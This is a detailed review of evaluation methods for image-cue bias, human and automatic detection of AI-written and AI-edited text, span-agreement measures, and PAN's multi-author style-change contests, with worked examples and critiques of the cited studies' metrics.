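Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs, rather than putting cues in conflict, and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. They disrupted local shape by cutting each photograph into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces, and weakened texture by smoothing fine detail while keeping most edges. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written names instead of icons, with an extra button for "not clear".

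| Viewer | Accuracy kept with local shape disrupted | Accuracy kept with texture weakened |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 62% | 87% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. The comparison between the two columns is weaker than it looks because the two manipulations are not equally strong. In their check on 800 images, shuffling preserved 18% of shape, by their measure, while smoothing with almost the same settings preserved 52% of texture. A viewer who relied equally on both cues would therefore probably lose more accuracy from the shuffling. They acknowledge that the manipulations don't fully suppress a cue and can add artefacts. Comparisons within a column are safer, and they show that the network with basic training depended on intact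 local shape much more than people did.

In March 2026, Kim and colleagues proposed a replacement measure that uses separate images for shape and texture, from 20 categories that people and models recognise easily. Each image is scored by the reciprocal of the correct label's position in the model's full ranking, so first place scores 1, second place 0.5 and hundredth place 0.01. The average score for each set of images is the model's shape or texture sensitivity. They tested this on networks whose numbers they stored at lower and lower precision, which makes a network less accurate. As the networks got worse, their shape bias grew under the old measure, but both sensitivities fell under the new one.

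Neither replacement presents conflicting cues, so neither can show which cue a model follows when they conflict. The original design can, at least for images in which both cues are recognisable. Geirhos and colleagues also used it to show that the preference depends on training. When they trained ResNet-50 on pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. An evaluator who uses cue-conflict images should report how often the model's answers matched the shape, the texture and neither, since the ratio of shape to texture answers can't distinguish a model that detects both cues from one that detects almost nothing.

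### Finding where the machine text starts

When a person begins a text and a model continues it, the exact boundary is known from how the text was made. *RoFT* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2020) presented finding that boundary as a game. Players read a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time, knowing that a person wrote the first sentence, and stopped when they thought a machine had taken over. In the pilot, crowd workers read news articles continued by GROVER, an early language model. Among 1,848 annotations from workers who passed an attention check, 15.8% identified the exact boundary, and the average guess was about two sentences late.

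The workers did not agree much with each other either. Across 6,115 pairs of annotations on the same passage in the unfiltered data, the two guesses matched in 18.3% of pairs and were at most one sentence apart in 28.4%. The workers received the same pay whether they were right or wrong, which may have contributed to the low agreement.

In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) analysed 21,646 annotations by university students playing a game, mostly with text from versions of GPT-2. The students found the exact boundary between human and machine text 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. In passages with some machine text, they stopped at a machine-written sentence 72.3% of the time, so they often noticed the change late rather than missing it. Some of the difficulty came from the game. In a few rounds the passage jumped to an unrelated news article, which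 should have been obvious, but students averaged only 2.75 points out of 5 in those rounds, compared with 2.08 overall. Students who received a detailed guide and earned course credit for their scores improved with practice, while a group that had neither did not.

These results are out of date, because both the models and the readers have changed. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found much greater skill among people who often use such models for writing. They collected 300 articles, half by people and half by models from 2024, including GPT-4o and o1-pro. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about one article. Four people who did not use such models for writing were close to guessing on the first 60 articles. They detected 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, though their average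 confidence was 4 out of 5.

The experts differed widely, which the majority vote does not show. One caught at least 87% of the AI articles in the first three rounds, but only 16.7% of those by o1-pro and none when o1-pro was told to sound human. Practice with feedback may help people notice such lapses. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers judged pairs of texts. Those who were told the answer immediately became more accurate, and their confidence came to match their accuracy better.

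Every text in these two studies was written entirely by a human or entirely by an AI. An expert who recognises an AI-written article by its vocabulary and vague, optimistic ending might still miss four AI-written sentences in a student's essay.

In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 21 people wrote opinion pieces with the help of a chatbot. Tabach warned half of them that a detector would scan their work. 251 judges then compared the pieces in 1,999 pairs and chose which one was "written by a human". They chose the warned writer's piece 54.13% of the time. Tabach concludes that the judges noticed something that measurements of vocabulary and sentence structure did not capture. But the significance test treats the 1,999 choices as independent, even though they concern only 21 pieces of writing. A few unusually natural pieces could produce a difference of this size.

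The question also had no correct answer, because both writers in each pair had access to the chatbot. The judges did not know this. The 54% therefore measures which texts seemed more human, and it can't be compared with the experts' accuracy in the study by Russell and colleagues. It also doesn't show whether people could mark the AI-written parts of such a text.

### Measuring agreement on spans

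If annotators mark parts of a text, an evaluator needs to know how well their marks agree. Ordinary measures such as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two annotators, require a fixed list of units that everybody labels. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, point out that no such list exists when annotators can mark any number of spans anywhere in the text.

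Suppose three readers mark the AI-written part of a passage of ten 20-word sentences. Ana marks sentences 6 to 10, Ben marks 7 to 10, and Cara marks only sentence 10. Ben nearly agrees with Ana and Cara does not, but some measures give Ben and Cara the same score for agreement with Ana.

| Measure | Ana and Ben | Ana and Cara |
|---|---|---|
| F1, exact spans only | 0 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa on boundaries | −0.125 | −0.125 |
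| F1 with credit for overlap | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Krippendorff's alpha on sentences | 0.81 | 0.10 |

Kappa is (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ), where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The passage has nine places where a boundary could fall, and Ana and Ben agree about seven of them, so *P*ₒ is 0.78. Each of them marks only one place, so two people who placed their boundaries at random would agree more often, with a *P*ₑ of 0.80. Ben's near miss therefore gets a negative kappa, which means worse agreement than chance, and Cara gets the same score.

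The version of F1 that Kasner and colleagues use gives credit for overlap. With Ana as the reference, all 80 words Ben marked are correct, so his precision is 1. He found 80 of her 100 words, so his recall is 0.8. Cara's precision is also 1, but her recall is 0.2.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Ana and Ben label one sentence in ten differently, so *D*ₒ is 0.1. With *D*ₑ at 0.52, alpha is 0.81. Unitized alpha extends this to continuous text by measuring the length of the stretches that annotators mark differently, so nobody has to divide the text into sentences first.

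Gamma pairs the annotators' spans so that their total mismatch in position and category is as small as possible, then compares this mismatch with the amount expected by chance. Unlike F1, it can give credit for two spans that are close together but do not overlap. It is undefined if one annotator marks nothing, which is a problem for tests of AI text because the correct response to a wholly human text is to mark nothing. Kasner and colleagues score these cases separately as 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of spans that the other annotator marked. The score is 1 if neither annotator marks anything, and 0.25 if one marks nothing and the other marks three spans.

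Boundary edit distance counts the edits needed to turn one annotator's division of the text into another's. If the evaluator treats a one-sentence shift as a near miss, Ben's boundary needs one shift to match Ana's. Cara's is too far away to shift, so matching it to Ana's takes a deletion and an insertion.

James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that gamma and the boundary measures have no standard scale for what counts as good agreement. Their values depend on the task, the size of the units and the tolerance for near misses. The measures are more useful for comparing two groups of annotators on the same texts than for comparing two datasets.

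A near miss can also change the whole passage's label. Ana's marks give the passage an AI share of 0.5 and Ben's give it 0.4, so with τ = 0.5, Ana's label is AI and Ben's is human. Under the any-part rule, all three readers label it AI. An evaluator should therefore measure agreement on the final label as well as on the spans.

### Facts, definitions and soft labels

Ana and Ben disagree about who wrote sentence 6, a factual question that a log of the writing session would settle. Some dataset builders never ask annotators this question. *LLMTrace* (2025), for example, used software to find the boundaries by comparing each edited text with the AI-generated original.

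Two teachers can both see from a log that a student wrote a sentence and a model rephrased it, and still disagree about whether the sentence is "AI-generated". More annotators or better training in spotting AI text wouldn't settle this, because the teachers already agree on how the sentence was written. They need a rule for labelling rephrased text.

Dycke and colleagues provide some evidence that a written rule helps people agree. The two researchers who checked 70 AI sentences by hand could see the prompts and had a policy to apply. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.88 on whether the request broke the policy on intent and 0.80 on whether the sentence broke the policy on content. People outside the research team might agree less, but both figures are far above the 0.25 that Dugan and colleagues measured among their student players, who had to guess the facts from the text. Even that figure came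 from a lenient test, which counted two players as agreeing if both stopped anywhere at or after the true boundary.

A project can find out which kind of disagreement it has by showing annotators the log and asking them to label the material again. If they now agree, they had been unsure of the facts, but if they still disagree, the definition probably needs revising.

Some categories remain hard to apply even with a fixed scheme. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven narrative functions, then repeated the task twice over the following months. Kappa between the expert's own attempts was 0.47 to 0.73 for the boundaries, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the functions. The expert had invented the scheme, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain the difference. One reader and three myths are thin evidence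 about AI text, but the result is a good reason to report agreement on boundaries and on labels separately.

A majority vote makes sense when the question is factual, no log exists, and the annotators have shown on known items that they can answer it. In the study by Russell and colleagues, the five experts meet the last condition but the four inexperienced readers do not, so a majority vote among those readers would still be a guess.

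A majority vote is less useful when annotators apply different definitions. Suppose six of ten annotators label an essay "AI" because it contains some AI-written text, and four label it "human" because the student wrote the first draft. The majority label is "AI", but the vote only measures which rule is more popular. It would be better to choose one rule or publish a label under each.

When the question is what people perceive, the evaluator should keep the whole distribution of answers. If six people see a cat in a cue-conflict image and four see an elephant, a majority label of "cat" makes the image look the same as one that all ten called a cat. James argues more generally that disagreement is not merely noise, and that recording who gave which answer can preserve legitimate differences between annotators.

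Collins and colleagues tested whether people's judgments of blended images help in training. They trained classifiers on 7,000 ordinary images and 2,070 blends, and measured cross-entropy, an error score that is lower when a model's probabilities are closer to the spread of people's answers. With mixup's own labels for the blends, the error was 1.65. Using the proportions that people perceived alone raised it to 1.78, but also softening each label according to how unsure people were lowered it to 1.48. The test may favour soft labels, since models score better when they reproduce human uncertainty. In a larger experiment that applied the perceived proportions to every blend, without the uncertainty, the error was 1.16, compared with 1.15 for ordinary mixup.

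Anyone who publishes a dataset with soft labels also has to explain what the numbers mean. A label of "0.6 AI" could mean that six out of ten annotators chose "AI", that one annotator was 60% sure, or that AI wrote 60% of the words. A detector that correctly estimates that AI wrote 60% of the words should not lose points because the label is 0.9, the share of annotators who thought the text contained AI writing.

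## How should text edited by both people and AI be labelled and tested?

When a model edits a student's sentences, the text is harder to label than when the two write separate paragraphs, because a single sentence can have two authors. AITDNA includes a full log of the writing session, but few other datasets do, so dataset builders usually compare the text before and after the edit. Some then assign each word to an author, some measure how much the text changed, and others label the text by the process that produced it.

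### One sentence, three kinds of label

Take the student's earlier sentence, "The results was very surprising for everyone", and three versions that a model might return.

| Model's version | Words that are new | Meaning | Process category |
|---|---|---|---|
| The results were very surprising for everyone. | 1 of 7 | kept | human-written, then machine-polished |
| Nobody had expected these findings. | 5 of 5 | roughly kept | human-written, then machine-polished |
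| The results were very unsurprising for everyone. | 2 of 7 | reversed | human-written, then machine-polished |

By word overlap, the second version is the largest edit because it keeps none of the student's words, but it makes much the same point. The third keeps five of the student's seven words and says the opposite. The paraphrase should matter most when checking whose wording an essay contains, and the reversal when checking whether a model altered a witness statement.

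The process category is the same for all three, because it describes who did what and in which order, not how much changed.

### Who is the author of an unchanged word?

In *HACo-Det*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a word which survives a paraphrase unchanged still belongs to its original author. They object to datasets that attribute every word of a paraphrased passage to the machine. Those datasets would label all seven words of the grammar fix as AI-written, while HACo-Det would label only "were" that way. For light edits, HACo-Det's rule is closer to what happened, since the student chose the other six words.

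The researchers started with 11,200 human-written texts, including news articles, stories, scientific papers and Wikipedia entries. Four models, among them GPT-4o and Llama-3, paraphrased selected runs of sentences. The finished texts average 3,934 words and about four paraphrased fragments, which make up 36% of the text. Software labelled each word in a paraphrased fragment as AI-written unless the same word, in the same tense, appeared in the original fragment.

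This rule checks only whether a word occurs in the student's sentence and ignores how the word is used. Suppose the model had returned "For everyone involved, the outcome was a shock." Four of the eight words ("for", "everyone", "the" and "was") also occur in the student's sentence, so the rule credits the student with half of the new one. But "the" is now part of "the outcome", a phrase the student never wrote. In a long fragment, common words will nearly always occur somewhere in the original, so the rule will tend to count them as human. Su and colleagues call the rule one of many potential definitions of authorship.

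The labels also depend on the student's draft, which the detector isn't given. If the student had written "Everyone was shocked by the outcome", the same finished sentence would still have four human words, but they would include "outcome" and not "for". A detector given only the finished sentence can't label every word correctly in both cases.

In part of *LLMTrace*, an English and Russian dataset from the company SALUTEDEV, people edited AI texts. Its software compares the two versions character by character, which can split a word. If an editor changes the model's "surprised" to "surprising", the first seven letters stay the same, and a further rule is needed to determine who wrote the word.

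In most of the 27,700 mixed texts in LLMTrace, each stretch has a single author, because a model either continued a human text or filled in sentences that the researchers had removed from it. This makes the texts easier to label, but they are examples of co-writing rather than editing.

Su and colleagues adapted seven detectors to label single words and combined the word labels into sentence labels. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for human text and AI text.

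| Detector | F1 on words | F1 on sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.433 | 0.497 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.501 | 0.533 |
| SeqXGPT | 0.513 | 0.674 |
| DeBERTa | 0.831 | 0.966 |

The researchers trained DeBERTa, a general-purpose language model, on HACo-Det's own labels. Fast-DetectGPT relies on how predictable each word is, and the researchers used the training data only to set its threshold. Detectors like Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.462 on words, which is close to guessing, perhaps partly because a single word gives them very little to measure.

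DeBERTa's higher score on sentences doesn't mean that it could identify which words survived a paraphrase. The models rewrote whole runs of sentences, so a detector can do well on sentences by identifying the rewritten stretch. To do well on words, it must also identify which parts of that stretch were in the original.

### Measuring how much changed

In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) measure how much a text has been edited instead of labelling who wrote each word. They argue that labels for single words cannot capture a case like the paraphrase "Nobody had expected these findings", where every word is the model's but the observation is the student's. Three of the four authors work at Pangram Labs, which makes the commercial detector Pangram, one of the systems they compare with EditLens.

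They try two measures. The first is the cosine distance between the embeddings of the original and the edited text. Embeddings are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance is 0 if the texts are identical and grows as they diverge. The second measure, "soft n-grams", is the fraction of short phrases in the edited text that match a phrase with a similar meaning in the original.

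Each measure can miss an edit that reverses the meaning of a text. Thai and colleagues point out that a text shortened only by deletion still gets a perfect soft n-grams score, so this measure could miss the removal of a "not". An embedding might also place a sentence containing "very surprising" close to one containing "very unsurprising", since the two sentences share a topic and most of their words.

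The researchers chose two cut-offs to turn a distance into a training label. A cosine distance of 0.03 or less becomes 0, a distance of 0.15 or more becomes 1, and distances in between scale linearly. A distance of 0.09, for example, becomes (0.09 − 0.03)/(0.15 − 0.03) = 0.5. The label does not measure the share of words that AI wrote.

They set the lower cut-off by looking at edits they considered too small to affect authorship, and the upper cut-off at the point that best separated heavily edited texts from fully generated ones. If a model rewrites a person's essay heavily enough, the essay therefore gets the same training label as one that a model wrote from scratch.

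#### What the annotators confirmed

Thai and colleagues checked the measures against the judgments of three people who see a lot of AI-generated text every day. In each of 100 comparisons, each person saw an original and two edited versions, and either chose the version with more AI edits or answered "tie". The researchers then treated each measure as a fourth annotator and calculated agreement using Krippendorff's alpha. When they ignored ties, alpha was 0.67 with cosine distance and 0.66 with soft n-grams. When they grouped the scores into bands so that the measures could tie too, alpha was between 0.48 and 0.55.

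This is only moderate support. Three of the six pairs formed by the four annotators consist of two people, so alpha partly measures how well the people agreed with each other. The edited versions had to be within 15 words of the original's length, so the study provides little evidence about edits that greatly expand or shorten a text. The annotators only compared versions, so they didn't test whether 0.03 and 0.15 are sensible thresholds.

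#### How well EditLens works

The detector has to estimate the extent of editing from the edited text alone. Thai and colleagues trained it on 60,000 texts. The human originals predate the release of large language models in 2022, and GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the edited and generated versions. The best models are fine-tuned copies of Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters. They estimate the probability that a text falls in each of four bands of editing, and the final score is the average of the bands' midpoints, weighted by those probabilities.

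The abstract of *EditLens* gives an F1 of 94.7% for two classes and 90.4% for three (human, AI-edited and AI-generated). The version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 keeps both figures. The detailed results contain two binary tests, neither with an F1 of exactly 94.7%. The model trained on cosine distance scored 95.4% at separating human text from text with any AI involvement, and 94.1% at separating fully generated text from everything else. The abstract's figure may be their average. In the three-class test, F1 was lowest on edited text, at 86.8%.

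Thai and colleagues report much lower three-class scores for other detectors, such as 72.7% for GPTZero and 69.5% for Pangram. EditLens had an advantage because the researchers trained it on texts they made in the same way as the test set. One baseline, the open detector Binoculars, also seems to have failed completely. Its scores on both binary tests are consistent with labelling every text as AI, including an accuracy of 68.6% and an F1 of 81.4% on the first test.

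Two other groups have tested smaller versions of EditLens. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) had three open models edit 1,000 human documents using 31 of the EditLens instructions. EditLens separated human from edited text well, with an AUROC of 0.94 or 0.97 depending on the version. It separated edited from generated text less well, with an AUROC of 0.71 or 0.85.

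*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports the other test. The detector's smallest version had a three-class F1 of 0.881 on the original test set but 0.674 on emails, which were not in the training data. Thai and colleagues reported 0.866 on emails for their large model. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that the headline figures apply to a smaller version of the detector or to a new kind of text.

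### Is editing a weaker form of generation?

A score that runs from "human" to "AI" implies that edited text lies between the two. Shan and colleagues tested this with 14 features of style. Compared with human writing, generated text had a more varied vocabulary and higher entropy, meaning that it relied less on a few frequent words.

Editing had a different effect. The researchers measured the change in each feature using Cohen's *d*, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. Variety of vocabulary rose slightly (0.24), but entropy fell (−0.28). The largest effect by far was a fall in lexical density (−3.10), the proportion of words that carry content rather than grammar. Lexical density did little to distinguish generated text from human text.

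A simple classifier that used only these features had the opposite strengths to EditLens. Its AUROC was 0.98 for distinguishing edited from generated text, but only 0.80 for distinguishing human from edited text. Averaging its scores with those of the larger EditLens version gave AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.94 respectively, so the two seem to pick up different signals.

The effects also depended on which model edited the text. GPT-OSS 120B raised entropy, while the other two models lowered it. The results are good evidence that a single scale from human to AI is too simple, but they don't show a style common to all AI editing.

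#### Separating scope from intensity

MixDetect replaces the single score with two. Bao and colleagues, from several Chinese research institutions, align each edited text with its original and classify every word as kept, substituted or inserted. A substituted word gets an intensity of 1 minus its similarity to the word it replaced, and an inserted word gets an intensity of 1. The scope *Q* is the fraction of words that changed, *M* is the average intensity of those changes, and the overall magnitude is

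*S* = *Q* × *M*.

Suppose the similarity between "was" and "were" is 0.9. For the grammar fix, *Q* is 1/7 (0.14), *M* is 0.1 and *S* is 0.014. For the paraphrase, *Q* is 1, and if its five words have an average intensity of 0.6, *S* is 0.6.

The two components can distinguish texts that have the same total. In a 100-word paragraph, 80 small changes with an intensity of 0.25 give an *S* of 0.2, and so do 20 insertions with an intensity of 1. The first could be a thorough polish and the second an added sentence. If every changed word counts as AI, *Q* alone is the share of words that are AI. As in a recording, deleted material can't be labelled because it is no longer there.

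Bao and colleagues trained the detector on the EditLens dataset. It separated changed from unchanged words with an AUROC of 0.885. Its estimates of intensity were less reliable, and for substituted words their correlation with the actual values was 0.384. A variant that predicted one combined score per word reached an AUROC of 0.945, so separating scope from intensity made the detector worse at finding the edits.

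These scores use "AI" to describe only the wording, so they leave out what a person contributed through instructions. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2026) proposes a measure based on information theory. It divides the information that the finished text shares with the person's input by the total information in the finished text. If a text takes 1,000 bits to encode by itself but only 400 bits for someone who already has the input, the person's contribution is 600/1,000, or 60%. In principle, a student could get credit for a detailed outline even if none of its wording survived.

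#### Lightly polished text

APT-Eval, a benchmark by Shoumik Saha and Soheil Feizi, tests how detectors respond to human writing polished by AI. Saha and Feizi ran twelve detectors on about 15,000 samples. Models either polished the texts to one of four degrees, from "extremely minor" to "major", or were told to change a set percentage of the words, from 1% to 75%. Thai and colleagues cite its finding that binary detectors often flag polished text as AI-generated. Whether those flags are errors depends on the derivation rule used to label the text.

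A detector that measures the extent of AI editing should at least give higher scores to larger edits. Thai and colleagues compared scores on APT-Eval with Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The correlation was 0.80 for EditLens and 0.62 for Pangram, whose scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1.

The degree of polishing that the researchers requested is a less reliable measure, because models don't follow such instructions exactly. Bao and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.578 between the requested degree and MixDetect's score, compared with 0.470 for EditLens. MixDetect's estimates suggest that models asked for heavier polishing mainly change more words, since *Q* rose steadily while *M* stayed fairly stable.

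### Labelling the process

In 2025, PAN, a series of contests in text forensics, used six process categories, which the organisers defined with ethical and intellectual accountability in mind (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*). Participants submitted 21 detectors. The best had a macro-F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.48 for the organisers' baseline, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model.

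The winner, mdok, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Its results varied greatly between categories.

| Category | Test texts | Recall of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Fully human-written | 34,509 | 62.7% |
| Human-written, then machine-polished | 43,154 | 85.2% |
| Machine-written, then machine-humanized | 25,234 | 68.2% |
| Human-initiated, then machine-continued | 22,802 | 73.5% |
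| Deeply mixed | 12,500 | 94.8% |
| Machine-written, then human-edited | 2,557 | 2.4% |

"Humanized" here means that a model rewrote the text to disguise its origin.

The first row matters most for false accusations. The winning detector put 37% of the fully human texts in a category that involves AI, nearly always "machine-polished", so a school that banned all AI use could not rely on such a detector.

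In the last row, the winner recognised only 61 of the 2,557 texts. It labelled 1,002 as human-written and machine-polished, which reverses the roles of the person and the machine. Bevendorff and colleagues suggest that human edits hide the machine's traces. The detectors may instead have failed because the kind of writing changed between training and testing. This category had only 1,368 training examples, mainly from LAMP, a collection of mostly literary passages edited by professional writers. Most of the test examples came from Beemo, in which experts edited models' answers to questions and other requests.

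The high recall on deeply mixed text may also be misleading. All 12,500 test examples came from one dataset, ALTA, which joins human and machine sentences in a few fixed patterns. A detector could do well by recognising the dataset's style or its abrupt joins, but neither would help it with an essay that somebody revised over several days.

#### Histories that don't fit

The six categories don't include text that a machine wrote and nobody changed, and the organisers removed such texts from the data. An essay copied straight from a chatbot, perhaps the most familiar case of AI cheating, therefore has no correct label in this test.

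Texts with longer editing histories are also hard to label. For one of the test sets, MBZUAI-CLEF, the organisers collected texts from their own daily work. People wrote drafts, GPT-4o polished them, and the writers then edited the result. None of the six categories describes this sequence. The organisers list the dataset as a source of human-written, machine-polished and "machine-written, then human-edited" texts, so some texts that people drafted are probably labelled as originally machine-written.

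In Beemo, both experts and models edited the machine-written answers. PAN counts the model-edited versions as "humanized", which implies that the edits were meant to disguise machine-written text, although they may have been meant only to improve the answers.

*Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) proposes a simpler scheme, with four classes based on who created the text and who edited it. Its detector, RACE, uses the structure of the argument to identify the creator and the style of smaller units to identify the editor, and it outperformed 12 baselines. Separate labels for the two roles would make an error like the winner's easier to interpret, because an evaluator could see whether the detector was wrong about the creator, the editor or both. They would still reduce a long exchange between a person and a model to two steps.

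There are no newer results for the six categories. Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of PAN 2026*, announced that the six-category task would not return that year. In PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026), the task is only to decide whether a human or an AI wrote each text.

### Does synthetic editing resemble real revision?

Researchers made most of the edited texts in these datasets by having a model apply a single instruction to a finished human text. EditLens collected 303 instructions, most of them written by chatbots. Nobody rejected a suggestion, restored a phrase or asked for another attempt. AITDNA, which contains logged writing sessions, is an exception.

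PAN's results suggest that this difference could matter. The winner correctly labelled 96.9% of texts in NLPeer, a set of peer reviews that models had polished or humanized to order. On MBZUAI-CLEF, the set from daily work, it correctly labelled 39.6%, and no team reached 48%. MBZUAI-CLEF has only 1,115 texts, ranging from emails to software documentation. The lower scores could be due to the mix of genres or the doubtful labels rather than the way people revised.

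Thai and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by applying nine built-in instructions from Grammarly, a popular writing assistant, to 197 human-written texts. EditLens scores followed a sensible order, with the lowest for "Fix any mistakes" and the highest for "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed". The test still differed from ordinary use because the researchers chose the instructions and kept whatever Grammarly returned.

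#### Human edits

A detector of AI editing shouldn't respond to revision by people. Bao and colleagues tested MixDetect for this on ArgRewrite, a collection of essays that people wrote and then revised themselves. Its average score was 0.011 for both the first and second drafts, and 0.594 for AI-edited versions of the same essays. The AI-edited version scored highest for all 86 essays. This is strong evidence that the detector doesn't simply react to polished writing, at least for this kind of essay. The human revisions were real, but the AI edits were made for the experiment.

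People's edits to machine-written text are harder to detect. When Thai and colleagues ran EditLens on two of Beemo's five task types, the score fell after an expert edited the text in 88.9% of cases, by 0.33 on average. MixDetect's score fell in only 66.5% or 70.4% of Beemo pairs, depending on the training data. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Thai and colleagues left out tasks such as summarising, where the model's answer was based on human text.

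After writers edited the model-written text in LAMP, its score from the main version of MixDetect fell in 96.8% of cases. The score fell by 0.309 in the regions the writers had edited and by 0.106 in the regions they had left alone. The unchanged words still came from a model, so their origin labels should stay the same. Their scores changed because the detector scores each word partly by its surroundings. A low score for one sentence is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote it.

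#### Repeated edits

It isn't obvious how the score should change when a model edits a text several times. Thai and colleagues applied five AI edits in a row to human writing, and the average EditLens score rose with each edit. A single AI edit raised the score of human-written originals by 0.38 on average, but lowered the score of AI-generated originals by only 0.05. They count the small change as a success because those texts were already AI-generated.

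Bao and colleagues argue the opposite, that a further AI edit should raise the score even if a model wrote the original, and MixDetect's average scores on Beemo rose by 0.03 to 0.16. EditLens behaves better if the score should measure how much of a text is AI-generated, since a fully AI-generated text can't become more so, but MixDetect's behaviour makes more sense if the score should measure how much editing models have done. An evaluator would have to choose between these meanings before deciding which detector was wrong on such texts.

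Drafts partly revised by AI also need their own tests. In OpAI-Bench, a benchmark from June 2026, they were often harder to detect than either the untouched human writing or the final AI version. A detector's accuracy on those two versions can therefore overstate its accuracy on the drafts in between.

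## How are documents by several human authors scored?

When several people write a document without a model, the attribute under test is who wrote each part. PAN, the contest series that ran the six-category test, has also run a contest on such documents since 2016. Its organisers have changed the question several times, so scores from different years often measure different abilities.

### Three questions about one document

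Suppose a charity's annual report has three passages. Author A wrote the first and last, and author B wrote the second, so the sequence of authors is A-B-A. In another report, three people wrote one passage each, so the sequence is A-B-C.

| Question | A-B-A | A-B-C |
|---|---|---|
| Did several people write it? | yes | yes |
| Where does the author change? | after passages 1 and 2 | after passages 1 and 2 |
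| Which passages share an author? | 1 and 3 | none |

The change points are identical, so a program can find both without recognising that A has returned. Grouping the passages by author also answers the other two questions, but change points don't determine the groups. A document with five changes could have from two to six authors.

A teacher checking whether a student pasted something into an essay might only need the change points, but needs the passages grouped by author to work out which ones are the student's own. PAN's *Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis 2026* (2026) also mentions gift authorship, where someone is named as an author without having contributed. Change points are weak evidence of gift authorship because they don't show how many people wrote the text.

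### What PAN has asked since 2016

The contest began with grouping passages by author. *Clustering by Authorship Within and Across Documents* (Stamatatos, Tschuggnall and colleagues, 2016) describes three tasks. In one, a main author wrote at least 70% of the document. In the other two, programs grouped the passages, and were told the number of authors in only one of them.

In the same year, programs also had to group whole documents by author, and the organisers scored this with BCubed. A passage's precision is the share of passages in its predicted group that are by the same author, and its recall is the share of that author's passages that are in the group. On the three passages of A-B-A, a program that treats every passage as the work of a new author has an average precision of 1 and an average recall of 2/3. Its F-score is 0.8, even though it fails to recognise that A wrote both the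 first and third passages. Likewise, in the document contest, giving every document its own author scored 0.821, and the best submission scored 0.822.

Tschuggnall, Stamatatos and colleagues (2017), in *Overview of the Author Identification Task at PAN-2017*, separated the two problems and asked teams only to find the borders within documents. Their main score, WinF, gives partial credit for a border close to the right place. The best of three teams scored 0.323, while a program that chose a random number of borders and spaced them evenly scored 0.289.

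| Year | What programs had to find | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | passages by the same author | correct groups |
| 2017 | borders between authors | borders in or near the right place |
| 2018 | whether there were several authors | a correct yes or no |
| 2019 | the same, and the number of authors | a correct answer and count, without any borders |
| 2020 | changes between paragraphs | a correct verdict on each pair of neighbours |
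| 2021–2022 | changes between paragraphs, and each paragraph's author; in 2022 also changes between sentences | correct changes and groups |
| 2023–2024 | changes between paragraphs, with topic controlled | a correct verdict on each pair |
| 2025–2026 | changes between sentences, with topic controlled | a correct verdict on each pair |

Since 2023 the contest has not tested whether programs can group text by author. The 2026 answer files give the number of authors, but programs submit only a list such as [0, 0, 1], where 1 means that the author changes between two consecutive sentences. Programs therefore get no credit for recognising an author who returns later in the document.

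The current score is macro-F1 over the two verdicts, "change" and "no change". Unlike WinF, it gives no credit for near misses. Suppose an 11-sentence document has one change, after sentence 5, and a program places it after sentence 6. It gets one miss, one false alarm and eight correct verdicts, for a macro-F1 of 0.44. A program that reports no change at all scores higher, at 0.47.

### When a change of topic looks like a change of author

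Suppose A writes a guidebook's chapter on local history and starts the chapter on food, which B then finishes. The topic changes between the chapters, but the author changes in the middle of the food chapter. A program that detects only topic changes would mark a change of author between the chapters, where there is none, and miss the real one. If A had written only about history and B only about food, the same program would get a perfect score without detecting any difference in how they write.

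PAN acknowledges that its earlier datasets covered so many topics that programs could detect a change of author from a change of topic. Since 2023 it has provided datasets at three levels of difficulty. Documents in the easy set cover a variety of topics, those in the medium set vary less in topic, and each document in the hard set has a single topic.

Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026), in *STEB*, provide evidence that the levels work. They tested 40 models that turn a text into an embedding meant to capture its style, none of them trained on the contest's task. Each model's score was the AUROC for telling same-author pairs from different-author pairs by the similarity of their embeddings. LUAR-CRUD, trained to give texts by the same author similar embeddings, scored 0.866 on the easy sets, 0.759 on the medium sets and 0.612 on the hard sets. CISR, whose training paired texts by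 the same author on different topics, scored lower on the easy sets (0.794) but higher on the hard sets (0.656). This was the best hard-set score of any model, but it is still much closer to guessing (0.5) than to a perfect score (1).

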